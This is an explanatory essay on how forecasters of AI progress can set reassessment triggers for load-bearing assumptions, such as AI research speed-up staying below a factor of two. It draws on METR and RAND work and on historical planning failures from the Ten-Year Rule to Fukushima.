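# Reassessment triggers for AI risk forecasts: how forecasters can notice that a key assumption has failed

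## What a reassessment trigger is

AI forecasters estimate when systems will reach some level of ability, or how likely they are to cause a particular harm by a particular date. Each estimate rests on working assumptions, which are claims the forecaster takes as true without forecasting them. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would substantially change the forecast or a plan built on it. A reassessment trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, after which the forecaster must reconsider one named assumption. It pairs an indicator (something observable that bears on whether the assumption still holds) with a threshold (the value at which the forecaster must reconsider it).

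For example, a forecast may assume that AI is speeding up AI research by less than a factor of two. Some speed-up is likely, because AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" in its August 2026 risk report, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Some outsiders had assumed much less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors). By 10 November Anthropic had changed its position and declared its threshold for a doubling met, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

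### Why a forecast needs assumptions

To predict when AI systems will match human researchers, a forecaster has to take a view on how fast computing power will grow, whether current methods will keep improving with it, how much money investors will put in, and many other questions. Each of these would need its own forecast, with its own assumptions. The forecaster can't continue this process forever, so they assume fixed values for some quantities and estimate the rest.

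A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much can hang on a fixed quantity. Suppose a forecaster judges that a dangerous capability lies six years away at the ordinary pace of progress. If AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.2, the wait is five years. At a factor of 2 it is three years, and at a factor of 3 it is two. These figures hold the speed-up constant, whereas better models may speed up the making of the next ones, in which case the wait shrinks further. Some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months, as METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* points out. (METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models.)

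The forecaster will usually attach a probability to her estimate, and it is tempting to think that this already allows for the chance that she has got something wrong. It doesn't allow for the failure of anything she held fixed. Say she gives a 10 percent chance that the capability arrives within three years, and that she worked this out with the speed-up held below two. If E is the arrival of the capability and A is the assumption, her 10 percent is P(E | A), the probability of E given A. The probability that a planner wants is

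P(E) = P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A).

If the assumption has a 20 percent chance of being false, and the chance of arrival is 60 percent in that case, the overall chance of arrival is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 20 percent, which is twice the published figure.

She could do this calculation herself and publish 20 percent, as careful forecasters do for the assumptions they have thought of. But the new figure depends on other claims she hasn't examined, including the one behind the 60 percent. Wide error bars don't solve this problem either. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that predict AI progress from trends in computing power. The modellers acknowledge their uncertainty with broad probability distributions, but the results still depend heavily on inputs such as the computational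 capacity of the human brain, for which estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

Plans can also depend on unstated assumptions. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government that plans to wait and see before it helps workers adjust to AI. That policy makes sense only if advanced AI is a long way off, but officials can follow it for years without ever stating that assumption.

### Three measures of AI progress

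To monitor the assumption about research speed, a forecaster needs to measure how capable AI systems are and how fast they improve. Three measures come up often.

An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The AI system may need only minutes for a task that takes a person hours.

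A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that in December 2025 METR put the model's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 percent success and 27 minutes for 80 percent, a tenfold difference on the same set of tasks. The upper end of METR's range for the longer figure was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited test data. Newer models have since gone well past these numbers, but a time horizon quoted without its success rate is still incomplete.

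The *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a response to the short useful life of individual benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems with known answers that researchers use to measure AI models. Good models soon score near the top of a benchmark. Sarma and colleagues show this with MMLU, a 2020 test of knowledge in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on it that year, and GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent by 2023. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so their scores barely distinguish them.

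Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, which puts models on a common scale even if they never took the same test. The score has no natural unit. For the question of research speed, the relevant measure is the slope, which is how many points the best models gain in a year.

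*AI research acceleration* is the factor by which the use of AI speeds up progress in AI itself:

acceleration = (progress per year with AI's help) ÷ (progress per year without it).

The running assumption is that this number is below two. The number is easy to confuse with the productivity of researchers. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules that tie its safeguards to what its models can do, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic later clarified the wording, explaining that readers could take it to mean either twice the progress in capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. Under the current definition, which Zinner quotes, a doubling means that one year brings the progress that would have taken two at the baseline pace, and Anthropic notes there that doubled productivity is a different idea. The two can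 differ greatly, because a researcher who writes code five times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to run.

The denominator is harder to estimate, because nobody observes the progress that a company would have made without AI. Suppose its models used to gain 10 points a year on the index and now gain 20, so the pace has doubled. If extra computing power and new staff would have raised the gain to 16 points anyway, AI accounts for a factor of 20/16, or 1.25, and the running assumption still holds. Anthropic handles this by comparing its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It also requires that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Automation need not explain all of it, so a company could meet Anthropic's threshold even if AI alone had sped up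 progress by a factor of less than two.

### From assumption to revised forecast

A working trigger has six parts, in order: an assumption, an indicator, a threshold, a reading, a review and a revised forecast. The forecaster first writes down the assumption so that, when a surprising result arrives, she knows which part of her forecast it affects. She then picks an indicator, such as the slope of a capabilities index for one company's models. Without an indicator, the assumption can fail without anyone noticing.

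The forecaster then sets a threshold, such as a slope of twice the earlier rate, sustained for a year. Without one, she can tell herself that 1.4 is close to the 1.2 she expected, later that 1.7 is close to 1.4, and so on, and never reach a value at which she has to reassess.

Somebody then has to take the reading, preferably on a date and by a method that the forecaster settled beforehand. If nobody does, the trigger can't fire. The choice of method can decide the result. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that when METR studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, its central estimate was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and dropped to 1.4 once it included models from other companies. A trigger with a threshold of two would therefore fire under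 some methods and not others, so anyone who picked the method after seeing the data could largely determine whether it fired.

People can agree on the facts and still interpret them in opposite ways. *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues' report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes this split over the growing use of AI in research. Some observers see it as a sign that fully automated research is on its way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Fixing a threshold in advance commits each side to stating what it would count as evidence against its own view, though it won't settle the dispute.

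Once the indicator crosses its threshold, the forecaster reviews the assumption by asking whether the indicator moved because of more computing power, a wave of hiring, a change in the benchmarks, or AI doing the research. Without this review, she may discard an assumption that is still true. If the assumption has failed, she finally revises the forecast. In the invented case above, raising the estimated speed-up from 1.2 to two shortens the forecast time to the dangerous capability from five years to three. If she doesn't revise the forecast, budgets and safety plans may still rely on the assumption after everyone agrees it has failed.

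### Triggers, tripwires and routine updating

Forecasters revise often, and most revisions don't need a trigger. When a new model scores slightly above the trend, the forecaster moves her predicted date a little earlier and leaves the structure of her forecast alone. In the notation used earlier, she is adjusting P(E | A), whereas after a trigger she reconsiders assumption A itself.

Forecasters fix assumptions because they can't keep updating a probability for every one. An ideal reasoner could, so in principle she would not need triggers. Each data point would shift her confidence in A along with everything else, and she would gradually abandon A if it were false. A forecaster who has fixed A instead explains each high score in some other way, such as an unusually good model or an unusually easy benchmark. A long run of such scores can pass without her ever asking whether research itself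 has sped up. A trigger substitutes for constant updating by making her reconsider A at a point she chose earlier, when she had less to defend.

A tripwire goes further than a reassessment trigger, because crossing it sets off a fixed action. The American think tank IFP has proposed one for automated AI research. Policymakers would specify which automated activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If developers exceeded a threshold, incentives would push resources towards other work. A trigger on the same indicator would only require someone to rethink a forecast. A false alarm from a trigger would therefore waste some analysts' time, while one from a tripwire might halt a project.

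A single threshold can also serve as both a reassessment trigger and a deadline for safeguards. If research speed doubled, a forecaster would have to reconsider the running assumption. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's plan to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development, by the time that doubling occurs.

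### RAND's recommendation

The phrase "clear reassessment triggers" comes from the RAND study, which Sarma and colleagues address mainly to the United States government. The study is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Because nobody can say when AGI will arrive, they want decision-makers to write contingency plans for an early arrival and decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider. They say triggers should be concrete and based on observable indicators, but they caution against turning indicators into tripwires. They argue for this recommendation but don't test whether planners who set triggers do better than those who don't.

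RAND gives two examples: when AI systems show that they can complete multiweek software engineering projects on their own, and when they have substantially automated more than 50 percent of AI research. In RAND's view, either observation would require planners to revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which AGI is far off.

The software example can be restated as a time horizon. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, so the trigger would fire when the horizon for software tasks reached 80 hours. RAND doesn't specify the success rate, and the tenfold gap for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much that choice matters. The kind of project matters too. In 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) predicted 50 percent horizons of years to decades by the end of the year, but only for tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are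 easy and cheap to check. A planner who counts such tasks would have to say that the trigger has fired or is about to, while one who has in mind a project with vague requirements, where only a person can judge the result, could reasonably say that it hasn't. Most large software projects also break up into small pieces, so a system might finish weeks of work without meeting any single problem that would take a person weeks.

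The 50 percent example is closer to the running assumption. If AI takes over half of the work of research and does it instantly, while the other half takes as long as before, research as a whole goes twice as fast, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2. In practice the automated half takes some time too, so by this arithmetic automating 50 percent of the work would make research somewhat less than twice as fast, and RAND's trigger would fire before the running assumption failed.

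But this picture assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work. If writing code takes almost no effort, they may run experiments they would never have attempted, and progress could then double with a smaller share of the work automated. So that share is at best a rough guide to speed, and a forecaster who waits for it to approach 100 percent will probably be late. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) made a related objection that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

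## Historical cases in which untested assumptions misled planners

RAND recommends reassessment triggers but does not show that they help. The nearest thing to evidence comes from official inquiries and historians' accounts of how planners kept relying on an assumption after it had failed. Four well-documented cases come from British defence policy, Israeli and American intelligence, and Japanese nuclear safety. In each case someone was keeping watch, but a different part of the trigger was missing or broken.

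### Britain's Ten-Year Rule

In August 1919, nine months after the First World War armistice, the British War Cabinet told the armed services to draw up their budgets on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. The government had to cut a military of several million people to a size the country could afford, and the assumption was a sensible place to start. Germany had lost, and Basil Collier acknowledges in *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's home defences, that for some years an attack on Britain from the sea was close to impossible.

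The first version of the rule would have expired in 1929. In July 1928, when Winston Churchill ran the Treasury and wanted savings, the Committee of Imperial Defence, which brought ministers and military chiefs together to advise on defence, proposed a new wording. The services were to assume that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years" (quoted in the British Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates*, 1928). The ten years now restarted every day. Keith Hancock and Margaret Gowing point out in *Between the Wars*, part of their official history of the war economy, that unless the Cabinet explicitly rejected the rule, by 1932 the assumed peace would extend to 1942.

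The Committee settled who would review the assumption and when, which many planners do not do. It asked for a review every year, by June at the latest, before the services drew up their budgets, and made its secretary responsible for reminding the prime minister. Any government department that came to doubt the assumption had a duty to ask for a review sooner.

No one had specified which observations, such as German rearmament or a Japanese attack on a neighbour, would oblige the reviewers to conclude that the rule no longer held, so they could renew it each year because war still seemed remote. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected in the Committee that nobody could rule out war for ten years from any given moment, but he lost the argument.

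The rule also discouraged work that might have shown it was wrong. The Chiefs of Staff, who headed the three services, couldn't describe the war Britain should prepare for, because the Cabinet had told them to expect none. In 1928 the officials who planned military supplies asked whether they should expect mountains or plains, a hot climate or a cold one, and whether there would be railways. Hancock and Gowing report that the Committee couldn't answer. Collier complains that the rule "begged the question" because strategic planning is meant to work out what wars a country may face, and the Cabinet had given the planners the answer as a premise.

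Early in 1932, with Japanese forces fighting at Shanghai, the Chiefs of Staff gravely warned the government, and in March the Cabinet dropped the rule. By then Britain had a lot of rearming to do. In 1923 the government had decided to build 52 squadrons for home defence as fast as possible, but later governments postponed completion to 1936 and then to 1938. Michael Postan estimates in *Introductory*, the first chapter of his official history of war production, that Britain spent an average of about £23 million a year on armaments in the decade to 1933, of which the Army got roughly £2 million. Only one of the four large armament firms of 1913 was left by 1934. The Army had 375 tanks in 1936 and officially classed 304 of them as obsolete.

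Dropping the assumption didn't quickly produce a new plan. According to Gibbs's *Grand Strategy*, ministers first tried to complete the programmes of the 1920s, which events abroad had already made out of date. They didn't ask their military advisers what the country now needed until July 1935, and the answers became policy early in 1936, almost four years after the rule ended.

The rule was only partly responsible for this. Gibbs also points to the foreign policy assumptions that made the rule acceptable and to the shortage of money, which the Great Depression made worse. Historians have since argued that the rule had little effect on the services' plans before 1924. Even with a well-designed trigger, the government would still have wanted to spend less on defence and could have found other reasons to do so.

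### Israel in 1973, and again in 2023

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence had considered war unlikely until early that morning. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), traced the error largely to an assumption known as "the conception". The assumption was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only alongside Egypt.

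The claim about Egypt took shape in the years after the 1967 war and had good evidence behind it, including secret reports of what Egypt's leaders were asking Moscow to supply. It also gave Israeli analysts a definite event to watch for, the arrival of the aircraft. But in October 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, dropped the condition and told his generals to prepare a limited war with the weapons they had. Egyptian troops would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, so they wouldn't need to defeat the Israeli air force first. After that, an analyst who kept checking for long-range aircraft could find nothing alarming until the day of the attack.

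Even the original condition was harder to judge than it seemed. The International Institute for Counter-Terrorism's *the mossad did its part* describes documents from Israel's foreign intelligence service that reported Egypt had long-range bombers and Scud missiles, which could deter Israel from striking deep into Egypt. An analyst could have argued that these weapons substituted for the air power Egypt lacked. The documents also covered bridges, assault boats and equipment for breaking through ramparts. After October 1972, this crossing equipment was a better indicator to watch, because an army needs it to cross a defended canal whether or not it has bombers.

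In the spring of 1973, events seemed to test the assumption. Reports pointed to an Egyptian attack in May, and Egyptian troops massed near the canal. The director of military intelligence, Eliyahu Zeira, judged war unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the danger more seriously and put the army on higher alert, but no attack came. Egyptian troops massed again in the autumn. An intelligence officer called Bendman told the Commission that the May episode was one reason analysts hadn't taken the new build-up seriously, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*.

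Analysts gave too much weight to their correct prediction that Egypt wouldn't attack in May. Egypt could have held off for many reasons, so the outcome was only weak evidence that Sadat was still waiting for aircraft.

By October the analysts had an explanation for each new report. They interpreted the Egyptian deployment as an exercise like those of earlier years and the Syrian deployment as defensive, although the Agranat Commission found that both were unprecedented in size. On 1 and 3 October, a lieutenant in Israel's Southern Command gave his superior papers describing Egypt's preparations for war, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Another intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack, according to Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*.

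Nobody outside military intelligence was well placed to catch the mistake. Its research department was the only body in the country that evaluated intelligence, so the prime minister, the cabinet and the army command all received the same assessment. The department's head, Arye Shalev, testified that he had treated the conception flexibly and had been ready to reassess it from time to time. The Commission reviewed the department's documents and found that his evaluations never departed from the conception. Shalev may well have been sincere, because people can easily stay willing to reconsider an assumption for years when no particular observation requires them to do so.

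The army also assumed it would have time to mobilise, which made the damage worse. Zeira had promised enough warning of an all-out attack for the army to call up its reserves in an orderly way. The army based its defence plans on that promise and prepared no detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular troops alone. Zeira gave the warning at about 4.30 in the morning and said the attack would come at six in the evening. It came at two in the afternoon, about nine and a half hours after the warning.

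Some writers think the Commission made too much of the conception. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends flexible working assumptions as normal in intelligence work, since analysts have to choose between alternatives and will sometimes choose wrongly. It also cites documents from the period as evidence that the conception didn't cause Israel's initial failure. The general point is fair and applies to every forecaster. But it doesn't account for the army's reliance on an absolute promise of warning, which the army could have avoided whatever it thought of Sadat's intentions.

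Almost exactly fifty years later, on 7 October 2023, the Palestinian group Hamas broke through the fence around Gaza and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The Israeli military's own investigations, published in February 2025, found that commanders had assumed that Hamas was deterred, that it didn't want a large war, and that they would get warning of a major attack. A panel of retired officers under Sami Turgeman reviewed those investigations later that year and also criticized the thinking behind the failure.

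Israel had better intelligence before the Hamas attack of October 2023 than it had before the 1973 war. More than a year beforehand, it obtained Hamas's plan for a very similar attack, which it code-named Jericho Wall, but officers judged the plan beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in the signals intelligence unit noticed that a Hamas training exercise closely followed the plan. The New York Times reported that a colonel praised her analysis but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. She had found a good indicator but had no way to make senior officers reconsider their assumption that Hamas couldn't carry out the plan. If commanders had agreed when they obtained the plan that a full rehearsal would require a new assessment, the colonel's opinion would have mattered less.

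### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found no stockpiles. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

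The analysts assumed from experience that Iraq had kept banned weapons and was hiding them. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than American analysts had thought, and that it had lied about its weapons programmes. After the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had few good sources inside the country. Iraq had in fact destroyed its stockpiles, mostly in 1991, but it had done much of this in secret and couldn't prove it.

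Analysts could have obtained several kinds of evidence against the assumption. Informants might have reported that the programmes had ended. Inspectors might have found nothing at suspect sites, several hundred of which they searched in the months after they returned in November 2002. But the analysts could explain such evidence by saying that Iraq was good at concealment. According to the WMD Commission, they had in effect shifted the burden of proof and demanded evidence that Iraq had no weapons.

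Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst believes an inspection would miss Iraq's weapons nine times out of ten if it had any. One empty site would then tell her very little. But if the inspections are independent, 20 of them would all miss the weapons only about 12 percent of the time (0.9 to the 20th power), so by then she should have begun to doubt that the weapons exist. If she instead believes that Iraq can hide everything from every inspection, an empty site is as likely with weapons as without them, and neither 20 empty sites nor 400 should change her mind. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has mistakenly assumed concealment so complete that no search could help her determine whether Iraq has weapons.

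The analysts also misread evidence that seemed to support their view. Satellite photographs appeared to show growing activity at suspected chemical weapons sites, but the WMD Commission found that some of the apparent growth might have come from the agencies photographing those sites more often. Doubling the number of photographs can double the number of trucks an analyst sees, even if activity at the site hasn't changed.

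A careful analyst in 2002 could have thought it likely that Iraq still had some weapons. Saddam Hussein's government had used chemical weapons, had deceived inspectors for years and still behaved as if it had something to hide. The agencies' more damaging error was to give policymakers a confident conclusion without making clear that it rested much more on old history than on recent evidence.

### The tsunami calculation at Fukushima

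On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. The water disabled most of the backup generators and electrical equipment, so the operators could no longer cool the reactors, and three reactors melted down.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the station, had assumed since a 2002 reassessment that no tsunami there would exceed about 5.7 metres. That year, a government panel of earthquake researchers concluded that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, the deep fault off that coast, including the stretch near Fukushima where none had been recorded. It estimated about a 20 percent chance of one somewhere along the trench within 30 years.

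In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that, if the panel was right, a wave of up to 15.7 metres could hit the station. Most of the reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. The engineers reported this to senior managers that summer, but the managers doubted the panel's view and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further. They set no deadline for acting and took no temporary precautions, such as making the generator rooms watertight. TEPCO gave the figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake.

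TEPCO had most of the parts of a reassessment trigger: a stated assumption, an obvious threshold in the height of the ground, and a calculated tsunami height far above it. But no regulation or company rule required anyone to act on an internal calculation. Asking for more research was a reasonable response to an uncertain result, and TEPCO could prolong that research indefinitely. The Japanese parliament's inquiry called the accident man-made in its 2012 report. It blamed regulators as well as TEPCO, because the regulators had known that a high tsunami could cut off the station's power and hadn't made the company prepare for one.

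### Where each chain broke

| Case | Assumption | What could have shown it false | Who was watching | What broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1919–1932 | No major war for ten years | Rearmament or aggression by a major power | Committee of Imperial Defence, Chiefs of Staff | **Indicator and threshold:** a yearly review with nothing specific to check |
| Israel, 1973 | Egypt won't attack without long-range air power | Preparations for a canal crossing under missile cover | Military intelligence alone | **Indicator:** still tied to a condition that Sadat had dropped |
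| United States, 2002 | Iraq has kept banned weapons and is hiding them | Repeated searches that found nothing | US intelligence agencies, UN inspectors | **Reading:** analysts took missing evidence for concealment |
| Fukushima, 2008–2011 | No tsunami above about 5.7 metres | The 15.7-metre calculation | TEPCO's engineers and managers | **Review and revision:** no duty to act and no deadline |

### Hindsight and the missing cases

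Warning signs are easier to pick out once the outcome is known, as it always is in an inquiry. Roberta Wohlstetter made this argument about the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American intelligence had many signals of the attack, her term for evidence that pointed to it. They arrived among far more reports that pointed elsewhere, to South-East Asia or the Soviet Union, which she called noise. Before the attack, nobody could reliably tell the two apart. Analysts also had some reason to treat the Egyptian build-up of October 1973 as noise, because they had seen a similar build-up in May come to nothing, though the October one looks like an unmistakable signal today.

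It is fair to judge a trigger by what planners could have learned from it at the time. By that standard, the Ten-Year Rule does better than its reputation suggests. Britain went to war on 3 September 1939, so the assumption that there would be no major war for ten years was correct until 3 September 1929. It was correct when the Committee reworded the rule in July 1928 and still correct, by about three months, at the first yearly review in June 1929. It was wrong by June 1930, but Hitler didn't come to power until 1933, and it is hard to name anything the reviewers could have seen that summer to show them the error.

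If the Committee had named a Japanese attack on a neighbour as its trigger, it would have fired in September 1931, when Japan invaded Manchuria. The Cabinet dropped the rule anyway six months later. A good trigger would therefore have gained Britain only months, much less than the years it lost by revising its plans slowly afterwards. Collier similarly suggests that the state of the defences in 1932 may matter less than what the government did with the seven years it had left.

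Japanese courts have disagreed about how far the Fukushima accident could have been foreseen and prevented. Criminal courts acquitted TEPCO's former executives, finding that the 2002 panel's view wasn't reliable enough to have obliged them to shut the station down. In 2022 a civil court considering much the same history ordered former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but a higher court overturned that order in 2025. In a 2022 case about the government's liability, the Supreme Court held that a sea wall built to match the 2008 calculation would probably not have prevented the accident, because the real earthquake and tsunami were much larger than the calculated ones. One judge dissented, arguing that watertight buildings could have been part of the response. Even when a trigger prompts a response, that response may not prevent the harm if it addresses only the danger the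 forecaster had in mind.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts doubted that better procedures could do much to prevent intelligence failures. He argued that failures recur because evidence about an enemy's intentions is ambiguous, and that each reform creates a problem of its own. For example, analysts who warn more readily raise more false alarms, and leaders learn to discount their warnings. If an agency appoints an official devil's advocate, colleagues come to treat the objections as routine. He also thought that in the best-known failures, the leaders who received the intelligence usually made the worst mistakes.

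Israel's later history supports Betts's argument. After 1973 the country gave other agencies a role in evaluating intelligence, and military intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing views. Both arrangements were still in place when Hamas's attack surprised Israel in October 2023. The argument also applies to triggers, since a leader who can ignore an analyst can usually ignore a threshold. But a trigger adds a record, written before the event, of what the leader agreed to respond to, which makes ignoring it more awkward but not impossible.

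A more serious difficulty is that governments set up inquiries after disasters, but not when planners rely on an untested assumption for 20 years and it turns out to be true, which must happen constantly. Suppose planners rely on 1,000 assumptions and test only 50 of them, and 2 percent of each group fail. Nineteen untested assumptions and one tested assumption would then fail. An investigator who studied only those 20 failures would find an untested assumption behind 95 percent of them and might well recommend more testing, even though testing made no difference to the failure rate.

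To learn whether testing helps, she would need to compare how often tested and untested assumptions fail, which requires counting the ones that held. The four cases don't include that count. They show in detail how each of these breakdowns can happen to capable people with ample resources, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, or of how many disasters a trigger would have averted for each false alarm.

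To count how often untested assumptions mislead planners, researchers would have to start from plans as they stood before anyone knew the outcome, including the many that worked. Few planners write their assumptions down clearly enough for that. Assumption-based planning begins by listing the claims that a plan depends on, so it at least leaves a record that someone could check later.

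## Finding the assumptions: assumption checks and pre-mortems

Assumption-based planning grew out of RAND's work for the US Army in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The Army had been planning its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by projecting current trends. RAND's researchers thought trends were a poor guide to such an uncertain future, especially once the Cold War had ended. They suggested that planners start with what they could know, the assumptions behind their existing plans. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) divided the method into five steps in *Assumption-Based Planning*. In a 2002 book of the same title, Dewar explains the steps through a plan for a dinner date on a restaurant patio.

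### RAND's five steps

Planners start by listing the plan's assumptions. Few organisations write these down, so planners have to find them through documents, interviews and their own observation. A dinner host will probably think of the weather and the traffic but may not notice he has assumed that his guest eats seafood.

The next step is to pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false before the plan ends. For example, the guest's availability is load-bearing for any dinner for two, but it is vulnerable on a first date and fairly safe on a spouse's birthday. This step keeps the work manageable, because a serious plan can contain hundreds of assumptions, and most are trivial or very unlikely to fail.

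For each assumption that remains, the planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show it has failed or is close to failing. For the dinner, a forecast of rain that morning would be a signpost. A reassessment trigger is nearly the same, except that someone must also act on it. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost should be unambiguous and that an adversary shouldn't be able to fake it.

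In the last two steps, planners look for shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to turn out the way they want, and hedging actions, which prepare them in case it doesn't. If the host's car has been unreliable, taking it to a mechanic is a shaping action and joining an auto club is a hedging action. To find hedging actions, Dewar and colleagues recommend imagining a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed and then making a new plan for it.

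These steps also work for the assumption that AI speeds up AI research by less than a factor of two. An AI company could shape the outcome by limiting how much research it hands over to its models, and hedge by improving its security early. An outside forecaster has no such control, but she can still hedge in a small way by preparing a second forecast that assumes a larger speed-up.

Dewar and colleagues admit that they can't prove the method works. Watching one plan succeed or fail shows little unless someone runs a competing plan alongside it, so they rely on whether planners find the method useful. Dewar's book describes some cases. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue, and the market turned down before the company had fully considered the alternative. In 1987 the team found that proposed military doctrine assumed the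 United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the military changed the doctrine. Dewar counts both cases in the method's favour, although the first assumption failed and the second held, so it is hard to see what outcome would have counted against it.

His more modest claim, which a sceptic could accept, is that a typical application turns up one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. The list also helps outsiders contribute. If planners give a newcomer a page headed with a warning that these are all the assumptions they could think of, the newcomer may well add one that was too obvious for the planners to see.

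### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a shorter exercise called the key assumptions check. The CIA manual *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) tells analysts to write down their current conclusion and then every premise, stated or not, that has to be true for the conclusion to hold. They ask why each premise must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions, and keep only those the conclusion requires. They also ask what information would undermine each remaining premise, and that information becomes a candidate indicator.

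The manual's example is the 2002 Washington-area sniper case. Many people assumed that the sniper was a white man with military training who worked alone and drove a white van. The killers were two black men, one of them a teenager, in a blue Chevrolet. An analyst who had asked why the sniper must be working alone would have found very little evidence that he was, and might have kept the search wider.

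Researchers have run few controlled tests of techniques like this, and the best-known ones concern a more elaborate method, analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts who use it draw up a table of hypotheses and evidence, then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem that required judging probabilities from evidence. Half had been trained in the method and used it, while the others worked however they liked. The untrained group was slightly more accurate. Simple statistics helped far more, cutting the error by 61 percent when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts.

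A key assumptions check requires much less of the analyst than a full table of hypotheses, so it may not have the same problems. But the main argument for it is still that it sounds sensible, and the table of hypotheses also sounded sensible but failed.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock objected more broadly in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018) that most of these techniques push analysts in one direction, usually towards doubting the prevailing view. An analyst who already changes her mind too easily will do worse if she uses them. A forecaster can partly protect herself by looking for assumptions that, if false, would make her forecast either too high or too low.

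### Assumptions in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. It also maintains a mathematical model of when AI will automate AI research. The model's main early milestone is the automated coder, an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone matters for AI risk because research could speed up sharply afterwards.

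*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives three forecasts, as of August, for when an automated coder will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo saw a 50 percent chance of it arriving by November 2027, Brendan Halstead by January 2029 and Eli Lifland by January 2030. Lifland also left a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the group revised its forecasts again in November, after METR's study of Anthropic.

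METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. A few of them can move the forecast date by years.

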